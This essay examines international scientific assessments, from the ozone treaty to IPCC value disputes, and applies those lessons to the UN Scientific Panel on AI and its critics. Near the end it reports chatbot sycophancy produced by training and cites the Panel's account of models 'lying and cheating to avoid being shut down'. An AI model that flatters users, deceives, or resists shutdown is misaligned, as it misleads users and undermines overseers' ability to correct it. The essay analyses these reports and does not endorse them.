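The standard example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but Western Europe mostly did not. For years, the United States and its allies argued that other countries should ban sprays as they had, while the European Community, whose firms had plenty of spare production capacity, argued for a cap on capacity.

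About 150 scientists then wrote an international assessment, published in 1986, for NASA, the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations Environment Programme and other agencies. They reported that the amount of the two main CFCs in the atmosphere had nearly doubled in ten years. Governments, which had been working from separate national reviews, now had a common one. In September 1987 they agreed to halve CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s, and they later agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

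Haas's *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with much of the treaty's timing and strictness. Some members worked at the American environmental agency and the UN. In Haas's account, the network's greatest success was influencing the American government and DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer. Once those two had changed their positions, other governments and firms faced a different situation, whether or not the science had persuaded them.

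Other scholars give more weight to costs and bargaining. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta argued in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994) that a country's position depended largely on how vulnerable it was to the damage and how much prevention would cost. Costs were falling for some of the most important countries. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and a global rule would keep rivals from underselling it with CFCs. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for the change.

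The science was also less settled in 1987 than the story suggests. British researchers had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had yet established its cause, and the negotiators officially left it out of their discussions. Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) argues that the hole influenced them anyway, by making precaution seem reasonable. On that reading, a frightening and unexplained observation helped bring about the agreement that Haas attributes to expert consensus.

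These explanations are largely compatible. A country's vulnerability to ozone loss is an interest, but no government could have known about it without scientists, because nobody can see the ozone layer. Substitutes, trade rules and money then explain why governments acted on that interest so quickly. The case therefore supports Pouget and colleagues' modest claim that shared knowledge is a precondition for cooperation, but gives no reason to think that it is enough. Agreement on the facts also left political choices open. The delegates in Montreal who accepted the assessment still had much to argue about, including who should cut first and who should pay.

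AI is a harder case than CFCs. A chemist can measure CFCs in a sample of air, and a handful of firms made most of them. Pouget and colleagues point out that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than even those of climate change, and more entangled in rivalry between states. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the substitute coolant that let consumers keep their refrigerators.

### Why the panels may not recommend

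Neither AI body recommends policies, and reporters at the July launch repeatedly asked why. One from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not proposed an international organisation to examine new models before their release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. He said that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen it advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

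This protects science from politics, and defenders of the rule think it also keeps experts from making political choices. If 40 eminent scientists told a parliament to require a licence for releasing model weights, a member who opposed this because she cared more about small firms would seem to be voting against science. Yet the scientists have no special knowledge of how much small firms matter. If they report only the likely effects of licensing, other politicians, whom voters can remove, have to win the member over. Bengio said at a discussion of the Safety Report in New Delhi in February, transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), that policymakers have to balance competing values and interests and that scientists "shouldn't make those choices". Switzerland's delegate told the General Assembly in June that the Panel's role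 was not to draft political recommendations or replace negotiations between governments.

The UN's committee on atomic radiation has worked under a similar division since 1955. It evaluates doses and their effects, and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings to set safety standards. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, believe that this separation has kept the committee credible for nearly seven decades. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN digital office that helps run the Panel's secretariat, so this is partly an insider's defence. But radiation science is fairly stable, as Pouget and colleagues note, and the committee does not assess the economic benefits of nuclear technology. The AI Panel has to assess opportunities as well as risks, which makes it much harder to avoid judging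 which risks are worth taking.

The people who present these reports do not always keep findings separate from policy advice in public. Guterres opened the July launch by telling governments "do not wait", then left the room out of respect for the Panel's independence. Later in the briefing, Ressa told a reporter that the most urgent shift in governance was from moderating content to regulating the design of systems, and attributed this to the report. At the New Delhi discussion, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and a senior adviser to the Safety Report, praised it for not crossing into policy and then said that "we all know what needs to be done". Bengio sees no problem with scientists campaigning in their own name, as he and Ressa both do. That position is consistent, but it is hard for an audience to separate the finding from the appeal when it hears both from the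 same person on the same morning.

Many of the governments that the reports are meant to help want recommendations. In June, Uruguay asked on behalf of the Group of 77 and China whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China repeated the request in its own statement. The Philippines wanted specific recommendations for developing countries. India, which belongs to the same group, warned the Panel against prescribing policy, and Bengio sided with India. The demand is understandable because a small ministry may have nobody to turn a neutral finding into a choice of policies, while a large one can use its own staff. A ban on recommendations protects governments' freedom to choose, but governments that already have advisers benefit most from it.

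As a possible compromise, Bengio suggested in New Delhi that scientists and economists could set out several reasonable policies, including doing nothing, and describe the expected consequences of each without choosing among them. This would help the small ministry a good deal, although somebody would still have to decide which policies are reasonable.

### Should governments help write the reports?

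Supporters of assessments disagree most sharply about the role governments should play in producing them. Some want governments to have little involvement so that nobody can accuse the scientists of taking orders, while others want officials to take part because those who have helped to make a report are more likely to use it.

Pouget and colleagues thought no single body could satisfy both sides, so they proposed two. The UN would run a slow and broad process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists produce reports together over several years. The negotiation would be valuable in itself because the officials involved would learn the subject and use that knowledge in other talks. A separate group of independent scientists, hosted by an organisation such as the OECD, would report every year on the risks of the most advanced systems. They could move faster and write more freely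 about uncertain questions, such as how likely future scenarios are. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic to reach political compromise, and a similar process for AI could have the same problem.

Developing countries asked for much the same structure at the UN. In February 2025 the Group of 77 and China called for a model "akin to the IPCC", with a plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by member states. Working groups of independent experts would do the scientific work. In a second statement, on 14 March, the Group of 77 rejected a selection committee and said the Panel had to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". Most of these countries have no leading AI company and few of the field's best-known researchers. Every state has a seat in a plenary, so that seat was probably the most reliable influence they could hope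 for.

Oweke, who describes the negotiations from the other side, says richer countries resisted government influence, and their public statements fit that account. France's delegate told the General Assembly in June 2026 that complete independence, including from considerations of "power and money", was an absolute prerequisite for the Panel's work. The European Union asked how the Panel would keep members' employers out of its internal deliberations. Few disagreed with that concern about employers, since by Oweke's account nearly everyone wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies.

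The richer countries largely got what they wanted, since the Panel has no plenary of governments, which leaves the world with two independent AI assessments and none that governments own. When the resolution passed in August 2025, the Group of 77 joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility did not mean it would give up its priorities, including a real part in nominations and a "strong intergovernmental framework". Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN against a purely scientist-led process, which they feared would dilute the treatment of AI risks and waste the legitimacy that comes from including every state.

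It is hard to say how much ownership would have achieved. Velasco and colleagues recall an international assessment of agricultural science, written by more than 400 experts between 2005 and 2008, which favoured ecological methods and criticised industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected its conclusions, even though governments had sat on its governing bureau and negotiated its summaries in Johannesburg. Taking part did not bind governments that disliked the result. The IPCC's record is better, but the comparison suggests that ownership works mainly when governments can accept the policies they expect to result from an assessment.

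Instead of a plenary, governments can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year. At the first session, in June, the Group of 77 asked how the Panel's work would feed into UN negotiations. Groups had five minutes each and single countries had three. The microphone cut off just after Morocco's delegate began to explain what would be different for governments in Geneva.

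## The critique of the IPCC: consensus in place of argument over values

Defenders of the AI panels expect political choices to stay with politicians as long as the experts make no recommendations. The IPCC has followed that rule for decades, and many scholars who study it doubt that the rule works. They disagree about what goes wrong. For example, one complaint is that scientists hide their disagreements and another is that they pretend to have no politics, and either could be true of a report without the other.

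### Agreement among scientists

The IPCC has tied its authority to agreement from the start. In the foreword to its first report, John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group on physical science, conceded that the authors had been unable to accommodate a minority of opinions, but he still called the report an "authoritative statement" of what the world's scientists thought. Mike Hulme treats this as typical in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, a chapter of the 2022 volume on the IPCC that he edited with Kari De Pryck. He writes that the panel presents its reports as authoritative because they express a consensus.

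Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who has written for the IPCC, accepts that consensus is useful. It brought some order to a confused public debate, and when experts can't agree, people may suspect them of not trying hard enough or of letting their own values intrude. But equally qualified experts can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and a group that must reach consensus may do so too early.

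Suppose 20 ice-sheet specialists all expect the sea to rise by at least half a metre by 2100, and five of them think two metres possible. All 20 can agree on "at least half a metre", but an engineer designing a flood barrier would also want to know about the two metres. Something like this happened in the IPCC's 2007 report. The relevant chapter gave little weight to new and still uncertain research on how ice sheets move, and the climate scientist James Hansen complained that its projections were far too cautious. Michael Oppenheimer and his colleagues argued that by then governments needed a full account of the uncertainties more than consensus.

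Hulme discusses several remedies. The IPCC could ask experts individually for their estimates, let them vote, or encourage minority reports, which the rules for its summaries allow but participants rarely use. Courts and parliaments also decide by majority, and most people accept the results if the procedure was fair.

These remedies deal mainly with disagreement about facts. If the IPCC had published the range of opinion on ice sheets, governments would have known more about how far the sea might rise, but they would still have had to decide how much to spend on protecting people who are not yet born. Hulme does recognise a further problem in the working groups on impacts and mitigation, where authors and governments often disagree about which questions are factual and which depend on values.

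### Arguing about science instead of values

Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, thinks more science often makes a dispute over values worse. In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), he argued that nature is complicated enough for every side to find credible facts that support its position. Suppose a coal-mining region and an island state disagree about how fast to close power stations. The region's politicians cite economists on lost jobs, and the island's cite oceanographers on floods. Both sets of studies may be sound, but each side attacks the other's models, partly because questioning a model looks more responsible than admitting to caring more about miners than about islanders.

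More research seldom ends such a dispute. Hoppe and Rödder, in *Speaking with one voice for climate science*, quote Sarewitz's remark from 2000 that scientists who do their job well raise new questions and uncertainties, "preventing, not achieving consensus". Sarewitz wants people to argue openly about their goals first and then ask scientists how to reach them. Until then, he wants scientists to give politicians the widest set of plausible interpretations and options. He and Hulme agree on that last point, but Sarewitz would expect the miners and the islanders to keep arguing even if every scientist agreed about the flooding.

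Sarewitz's order of events is hard to put into practice. People can hardly rank their goals before they know roughly what they would have to give up for each, and sometimes a discovery changes what they want. Few governments had any policy on the ozone layer before chemists warned that it was at risk. His argument works best for old controversies in which the main facts are already known and the parties have had time to take positions.

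Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, focuses more on how scientists behave. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he contrasts two kinds of decision. People in a building with a tornado approaching all want to survive, so a good forecast is more or less enough for them to decide what to do. People who disagree about abortion want different things, and medical research will not settle the matter for them. Pielke accepts open campaigning by scientists but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which they claim that the evidence requires the policy they favour. An honest broker sets out a range of options and leaves the choice to others.

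The IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change contains a mild example of an unstated value judgement. The IPCC describes the report in its introduction as "not a prescription for policy implementation", but states a page later that a "prudent way to deal with climate change" combines cutting emissions, adapting to warming and doing more research. How much a society should spend on caution is a value judgement, and the IPCC makes it implicitly by calling this combination "prudent". It did add that the right mixture would differ from country to country.

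Pielke's charge is also hard to prove. Loaded words are easy to find in a report, but "stealth" implies that the writers knew the words were loaded. Whoever wrote "prudent" may have thought that no sensible person would object.

### The price of a life in 1995

The same 1995 report caused one of the IPCC's most bitter disputes. Its economists wanted to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. That damage includes deaths, so they had to assign deaths a monetary value.

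They used the "value of a statistical life", which *The Use of Average Damages*, part of the IPCC's 2001 report, explains with an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $10 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average. The value of a statistical life in that community is therefore $1 million. In a poorer community where each person could spare only 67 cents for the same protection, it would be $67,000, although the people there may want to live just as much.

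Fred Pearce's 1995 New Scientist article, *Global row over value of human life*, reports that the IPCC chapter valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. Suppose warming kills 80,000 people in poor countries and 20,000 in rich ones. The table shows the cost of those deaths under three sets of values per life.

| Price of a life | Deaths in poor countries | Deaths in rich countries | Total |
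|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 in poor countries, $1.5 million in rich ones | $8 billion | $30 billion | $38 billion |
| $380,000 everywhere (the average) | $30.4 billion | $7.6 billion | $38 billion |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $120 billion | $30 billion | $150 billion |

Using an average price keeps the total the same but raises the poor countries' share from 21 to 80 per cent. Using the rich countries' price for everyone nearly quadruples the total. The real estimates also included damage to farms, coasts and much else, but the IPCC's 1995 summary similarly reports that an average price could leave global damage unchanged while shifting much more of it to developing countries, and that the rich countries' price would raise the total several times over.

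The total mattered because people compared it with the cost of acting. The economists put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 per cent of world output. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, pointed out that preventing the doubling was supposed to cost more than 2 per cent. Governments could conclude from those figures that letting the planet warm was cheaper.

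Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, priced every life at $1.5 million and estimated damage of between 12 and 130 per cent of world output in 2050. They also made many other changes, including counting deaths from malaria and malnutrition, allowing for more warming, and pricing wetlands and other losses in poor countries at rich countries' rates. Their range therefore can't show how much of the difference from the economists' estimates came from the price of a life, and it depended on value judgements at least as much as those estimates did.

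David Pearce, a London economist who co-wrote the chapter, refused to revise it. He told New Scientist that the dispute was about "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He was right that averaging the values would have changed the overall conclusion very little, and that no scientific finding required the higher price for everyone. But no finding required the unequal prices either. Economists can measure what people would pay to avoid a risk, but not whether a sum limited by poverty should decide how much a death counts in a global decision.

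Placing a lower value on life in poorer countries is easier to defend when a government is planning its own spending. If a poor country used a rich country's value of life to plan its roads, it would spend money on crash barriers that its people might prefer to spend on food. This defence is much weaker when people in rich countries cause a large part of the danger and most of the deaths are in poor countries. This is one reason Meyer and Cooper wanted to ask how much compensation people would accept for a risk, an amount that their income does not limit.

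The economists were thus the first to decide whose losses should count for how much, and they used their profession's usual method. Governments then rejected their answer. India Environment Portal's *Choppy weather at climate meet* (1995) lists India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru among the objectors when the IPCC met in Geneva from 24 to 28 July. Delegates vetoed the chapter's summary, and the meeting ended in deadlock.

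In the version that governments eventually approved, the IPCC acknowledges "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" and warns that almost all the studies assign lower monetary values to lives in developing countries. The process therefore exposed the value judgement, though only after a veto. Yet Lean (1995), in *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World*, had already published the figures in a British Sunday newspaper the day before the meeting began. The unpublished documents he had seen stated that the calculations "reflect discrimination against the less well off".

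The approved summary handles another question, the choice of discount rate, very openly. Economists use this rate to compare costs today with damage in the future, and the higher it is, the less the future counts. The IPCC calls the choice "a question of values" and shows its effect. Damage worth $1,000 a century from now counts as $370 today at a rate of 1 per cent, but as only $7.60 at 5 per cent. A minister can see that this technical choice determines how much weight the interests of future people receive, and can ask which rate was used for any estimate.

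The IPCC's treatment of statistical lives changed as well. In 2001 the IPCC reported that many analysts found it unacceptable to use unequal values for a policy that the international community decides together. It described using an average for all countries instead, which one group of researchers had put at about 1 million euros, and explained that this gives more weight to what poorer people are willing to pay. Using the average is still a value judgement, but the explanation lets readers see that.

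### Countries grouped by income in 2014

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's new report on mitigation. The scientists' draft included diagrams that sorted countries into four groups, from low to high income, to show where emissions came from. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, compared the final text with a leaked draft and found that these diagrams were among the most conspicuous cuts. According to Business Insider, they showed that growing populations and economies in the developing world, mainly in China and other large countries, were the biggest reason for the rise in emissions.

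The diagrams touched on the hardest question in the climate negotiations, which is who should pay. The 1992 climate convention divides countries into developed and developing, and gives the developed ones greater responsibilities. Most developing countries wanted to keep that division in the next treaty. Diego Pacheco, who led Bolivia's delegation in Berlin, said these countries worried that four income groups in an IPCC document would help industrialised countries reopen the argument over how to share the burden.

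The diagrams depended on analysts' choices as well as on facts, so this was not simply a case of governments censoring an awkward fact. Suppose a country emits 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 and 9 billion in 2010, and moves from the low-income to the upper-middle-income group in between. If analysts sort countries by their income in 2010, the increase of 5 billion tonnes appears in the upper-middle group, but if they sort by income in 1990, it appears in the low-income group. If they sort again every year, the country's emissions move from one group to the other when its income group changes. All three charts are accurate. A fourth chart, showing each country's total emissions since 1850, would draw attention to Europe and the United States instead.

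In July, IPCC authors drew different lessons in three articles in the journal *Science*. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi wrote the first, *Getting serious about categorizing countries*. Carbon Brief, a British climate website, reports that Victor considers it impossible to separate the IPCC's conclusions from policy, which suggests that the panel could not avoid such fights by keeping to clear-cut science.

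Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation*, defended the governments' role. They thought that complaints about government overreach rested on "a misleadingly simple interpretation" (quoted in National Geographic, 2014), and they believed a summary insulated from governments would matter less to policy. They wanted scientists and policymakers to talk more, and earlier, while the reports were still taking shape. According to SpaceDaily's *IPCC must consider alternate policy views*, they also analysed emissions by countries' income growth to show how authors might present emissions data differently.

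Ottmar Edenhofer, the German economist who co-chaired the working group, wrote separately that the approved summary was still scientifically credible, because authors had been present to keep it consistent with the full report. But he was unhappy about what had happened. The Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* quotes him as saying that the real challenge was the "entanglements of facts and values". He said his team had tried to state its assumptions openly and discuss facts and values together, and that this approach "came under attack in Berlin".

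The three articles disagree about how much governments should interfere, but none claims that better science would have let the IPCC avoid the value question. The IPCC authors had given one answer to it, perhaps without meaning to, when they chose the income groups. Governments then removed that answer without replacing it, so a reader of the summary would not learn that there had been anything to argue about.

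In an essay for the Green European Journal, Kari De Pryck, a political scientist who has written a history of the IPCC, argues that the panel's deliberations are political because climate change is a political problem. She calls the idea that consensus could return discussion to a rational basis "illusory". Yet the finished reports show little sign of politics, because delegates must avoid thorny subjects to reach universal agreement. The resulting message may be damning, but it "neither upset[s] nor blame[s] anyone". She thinks this does damage because the public never sees the argument and gets the impression that a technocratic elite can go on managing the crisis.

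Pielke wants scientists to keep advocacy out of their assessments or declare it. De Pryck wants the IPCC to stop claiming neutrality and to work with civil society groups as well as governments. De Pryck's proposal may not have helped in Berlin. Including environmental groups would have brought in more points of view but also given governments a reason to disown the result.

The Potsdam Institute notes that deleting material from the summary does not change the underlying chapters or the longer Technical Summary. John Broome, a philosopher who helped to write the report, complained in The Philosophers' Magazine (2014) that the Technical Summary is fuller and more reliable than the shorter summary but that its name puts people off. Many developing countries registered conditions when they accepted the long report, according to Third World Resurgence, a magazine published by a network of campaigners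 in developing countries.

The approval process hid the value question from people who read only the summary, but the leak and the articles in *Science* exposed it to everyone who followed the subject. This only partly answers the charge of depoliticization, because the summary is what ministers are most likely to read, and the IPCC can't rely on someone leaking the draft each time.

### Carbon removal in the scenarios

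Carbon removal entered the IPCC's scenarios without any such dispute. In *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics* (2018), Silke Beck and Martin Mahony use this case to argue that an assessment can shape the future it describes, a power they call "performative". A report that treats one option as realistic and omits another affects what politicians consider, even if everything in it is accurate and it makes no recommendations.

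The critique begins with the IPCC's decision in April 2006 to stop producing emissions scenarios itself. Instead, it would ask research groups that run economic models to produce them, and would then assess the results. This was meant to protect its position as an assessor of other people's research. The older scenarios had started from descriptions of how societies might develop, whereas the new ones started from the amount of extra heat that greenhouse gases would trap in 2100, and modellers looked for ways to get there. The most ambitious was RCP2.6, named after 2.6 watts of extra heating per square metre. Modellers used it to study how the world might keep warming below 2°C.

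Models of this kind usually search for the cheapest route. Suppose it costs $50 to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide today, and the modellers assume that removing a tonne from the air will cost $200 in 60 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the future $200 counts as about $11, so the cheapest route is to delay the cut and rely on removal. At 1 per cent it counts as about $110, so the cheapest route is to cut now. The result depends on the assumed price of a technology that hardly exists yet and on the discount rate, which the IPCC called a question of values in 1995.

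Beck and Mahony write that the models came to routinely assume that later this century people would remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they added. They would do this mainly by burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, on a scale nobody had achieved. Emissions could then "overshoot" the limit for some decades and come back down. Beck and Mahony doubt that the older scenarios, which had to be socially plausible, would have included this technique. By moving away from social forecasting to stay neutral, the IPCC may have let in a much more speculative assumption.

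The assumption became a policy path in several steps. Modellers found that removal made the 2°C limit reachable in their scenarios. The IPCC assessed these scenarios and reported them to governments, which could then commit to the limit without the immediate emissions cuts it would otherwise have required. Officials and researchers began to discuss overshoot and net zero emissions as ordinary parts of climate policy. The IPCC's categories may have helped. In 2001 it classed the capture and burial of carbon dioxide as geoengineering, a word that makes many people nervous. It reclassified the technique as mitigation in 2007, and in 2014 it also classed as mitigation the version that captures carbon dioxide from burning plants.

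The value question was how much risk people alive today may leave to later generations. If carbon removal on this scale proves impossible, those generations will inherit warming they cannot reverse. Beck and Mahony add that overshoot favours countries with high emissions now, because they have to do less in the near term, and that the plantations would displace people and compete with food crops. Modellers answered the value question when they judged pathways by low cost and left out those without overshoot. They probably did not mean to decide what people today owe later generations, since their task was to find a route to a given end point.

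The modellers have a good defence. Beck and Mahony themselves report that the low pathway was included because scientists wanted to keep policymakers' options as open as possible. If they had excluded carbon removal as too speculative, some models might have produced no pathway that met the 2°C limit, and the IPCC would have seemed to tell governments to give up on it, which would have been at least as political. It would have been better to publish scenarios with and without large-scale removal side by side and explain who bears the risk in each.

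The scenarios' effect on what governments did is uncertain. In 2018 Beck and Mahony wrote only that the idea of overshoot was beginning to have concrete effects on policy discussions. Governments had been slow to cut emissions since the 1992 convention and could have kept delaying without a model. The scenarios may have made that delay look respectable without causing it.

The value judgement was harder to see here than in the disputes over lives or income groups. Specialists argued about RCP2.6 from the start, and in 2018 the European academies' science advisory council warned that too much optimism about carbon removal could do irreversible damage to future generations. But the judgement lay in the settings of models that outside groups had built, so delegates in a plenary had no obvious sentence to strike out.

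### Changes at the IPCC and misuse of the critique

De Pryck writes that natural scientists long dominated the IPCC, and that it tried to bring in more social scientists and more analysis of politics and ethics after critics accused it of depoliticizing the climate. Its 2014 mitigation report included a chapter, *Social, Economic and Ethical Concepts and Methods*, on the sort of question that had surprised the economists in 1995. The geographic mix of contributors has changed more slowly. The IPCC took adaptation seriously only in its third report, in 2001, after scientists from developing countries had pressed for it. Scientists from these countries made up only about a third of the contributors to the sixth report.

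A team with more disciplines is more likely to notice a value judgement, but that doesn't ensure that the judgement reaches the summary, as the philosopher and the economists found in 2014. Still, several of those economists, including Edenhofer, remained loyal to the IPCC. In an article about reforming its work on economics, Chan, Carraro and colleagues (2016) call the panel the most visible line of public communication between scholars and policymakers.

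Opinion among climate researchers is similarly mixed. In 2015 Hoppe and Rödder surveyed 138 members of a German research consortium about the IPCC's policy of speaking with one voice and found moderate support. Researchers in the traditional climate sciences supported it significantly more than social scientists and those in the life and geosciences did. Results from one consortium can't be generalized to the whole field, but the pattern makes sense. Physicists who study whether people are warming the planet work on a question where agreement is strong and hard-won, while social scientists who study what to do about it are more likely to feel that a single voice doesn't represent them.

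People who reject climate science have also used the critique. The writer Lawrence Solomon seized on a statement in an article by Hulme and Mahony that "only a few dozen experts" had worked on one IPCC finding. Solomon told his readers that, according to Hulme, the IPCC had misled the public into believing that thousands of scientists backed its claims. Skeptical Science's *IPCC reflects scientific consensus on climate change* quotes Hulme's denial: "I did not say the 'IPCC misleads' anyone". He had meant that other people's inflated descriptions of the consensus could mislead. In any large science, only a few dozen people know a given question well enough to assess it, so the small number does not weaken the finding.

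Defenders of the IPCC can fairly ask critics to be careful about how others will use their words. But Hulme points out that attacks like Solomon's draw on the same belief as the IPCC's own publicity, that proper science ends in unanimity. Anyone who believes this can dismiss a report because of a single dissenter. Sarewitz similarly warned in 2011 that a claim of consensus leads the public to expect infallibility.

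Hulme reports high confidence among specialists that people are changing the climate, and the critique does not question this basic finding. He contrasts it with questions such as how fast the Antarctic ice sheets might add to sea level, where confidence is low. A summary that clearly separates high-confidence findings from low-confidence ones is harder for a writer like Solomon to quote selectively, although he could still do so.

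## The critique applied to AI: responsibility, ownership and the spread of AI as settled matters

In 2026 the online magazine Tech Policy Press published three articles that criticise the UN Panel in much the way scholars have criticised the IPCC. The articles argue that the Panel hides who is responsible for what AI systems do, accepts their current ownership, and assumes that every country should adopt them. Here, as with carbon removal in the IPCC's scenarios, critics think the experts built an answer to a political question into their description of the facts, where few readers would notice the choice.

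### Four definitions of AI

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, begins the argument about responsibility by comparing the Panel's definition with two from the OECD and one from the European Union's AI Act. The table shows the wording that changed.

| | Objectives | Autonomy | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions |
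| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | Infers from its input how to generate outputs, which now include content |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Same as OECD, 2023 |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | "varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" | Systems "perceive, learn and act"; outputs now include actions |

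Salvaggio sees a trend in which designers and developers gradually disappear. The table only partly supports this. The OECD dropped "human-defined" and "designed" in 2023. The EU restored "designed" but not "human-defined", and the Panel left out both. The Panel was also the first of the three to omit objectives altogether.

There is a technical reason not to say that people define a system's objectives, since an objective can be implicit in the training examples. A company can train a spam filter on messages that users have marked as junk, without anyone writing down what counts as junk. But people at the company still chose those examples and decided that the filter was good enough to release, so the Panel could have avoided "human-defined objectives" and still mentioned that people design and train these systems.

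The omission may not matter much in practice. A law can define a medicine without mentioning drug companies and make the companies liable in another clause. The AI Act similarly defines AI systems separately from the "providers" and "deployers" who have duties under it. The Panel's definition has no legal force. Salvaggio reasonably worries that countries without their own AI researchers will have no other frame of reference, but the article came out about two weeks after the report and gives no example of a government that had copied the definition.

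### Who makes a chatbot flatter people?

Salvaggio has a stronger case against the way the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the behaviour of AI systems. The article calls this "the system from nowhere", meaning that the Panel writes about what models do as if nobody had built them. One example is its account of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations and create emotional attachment.

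Developers produce much of this tendency to flatter during training. They show people several answers to the same question, ask which is best, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the adjusted model agrees with them more. A company that wanted less flattery could give its raters different instructions, penalise flattering answers or delay the release. The Panel mentions that people like agreement and that some systems are "rewarded for validation", but it doesn't say who rewards them. A legislator who read only that passage might conclude that the problem lies with chatbots and their users.

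Salvaggio goes too far, though, in calling such behaviour engineered rather than emergent. Developers can cause a behaviour without wanting it, or even knowing about it until users complain. The article elsewhere describes sycophancy more accurately as a byproduct of a business model. Developers are still responsible for harm they cause unintentionally.

The best reply to the article is in the Preliminary Report, where the Panel states that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", not individual outputs. Salvaggio quotes this sentence with approval but says that much of the report undermines it. The sentence comes from the section on information and persuasion and concerns systems that target people, amplify content and shape behaviour, so it doesn't prove that the Panel takes the same view of AI in general.

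The Panel makes similar points elsewhere. It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". It reports that post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text, can make the model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and that prompting can add another 27 per cent. It writes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It also says that teaching the public about AI cannot replace developers' responsibility, and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. In a separate message quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the co-chairs complain that the most important decisions about humanity's future belong to "a handful of companies and a handful of governments".

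The people responsible appear more in some parts of the report than in others, so Salvaggio's claim that they are "effectively absent from the report" isn't true. The Panel names firms and their decisions when it discusses persuasion or market power. Its discussion of deception and loss of control mostly describes what models do, such as "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down", without saying who gave the models their goals and instructions. One likely cause is that the Panel uses the vocabulary of each literature it reviews, and economists and media scholars study firms while safety researchers study models.

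Some of the article's smaller criticisms do not match the Panel's text. Salvaggio writes that the chapter on evidence relies on test scores without acknowledging their limits. But the first section of that chapter explains that models may have memorised the answers, that many tests have become too easy, and that models may recognise when someone is testing them. Salvaggio also writes that the Panel treats copyright only as an obstacle to building AI. The Panel does so once, in a list of conditions for attracting private investment, but it also asks how copyright law can adapt to AI. The complaint about the workers who label training data is more accurate. The Panel calls human-labelled data a bottleneck and wants more research on annotation as part of the supply chain, but it does not mention the annotators' pay or conditions.

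Salvaggio recommends the IPCC as a model because it reminds the world year after year that human activity causes global warming. The IPCC is good evidence that a scientific body can name a human cause and remain neutral. But "human activity" covers everyone, and when IPCC authors showed in 2014 which groups of countries had driven the rise in emissions, governments removed the diagrams from the summary. The Panel could easily say that people design AI systems. Saying that one company's decision caused a particular harm would require evidence that companies mostly keep to themselves, and would probably meet much more resistance.

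### Concentrated power and the spread of AI

The Panel is fairly blunt about ownership. Computing power is even more concentrated in the United States than the development of notable models. By the Panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China has 15 per cent, and all other countries together have 10 per cent. At each of three steps in the supply chain, a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. In cloud computing, a type of fast memory, and paid access to large models, the three biggest companies in each market together have over 60 per cent.

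The Panel warns that this lets firms charge high prices and could help them capture their regulators. If income moves from workers to the owners of AI, countries that depend on taxing wages could lose revenue. The gap will be hard to close, because the largest American cloud companies are on course to spend about $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up from about $150 billion in 2023.

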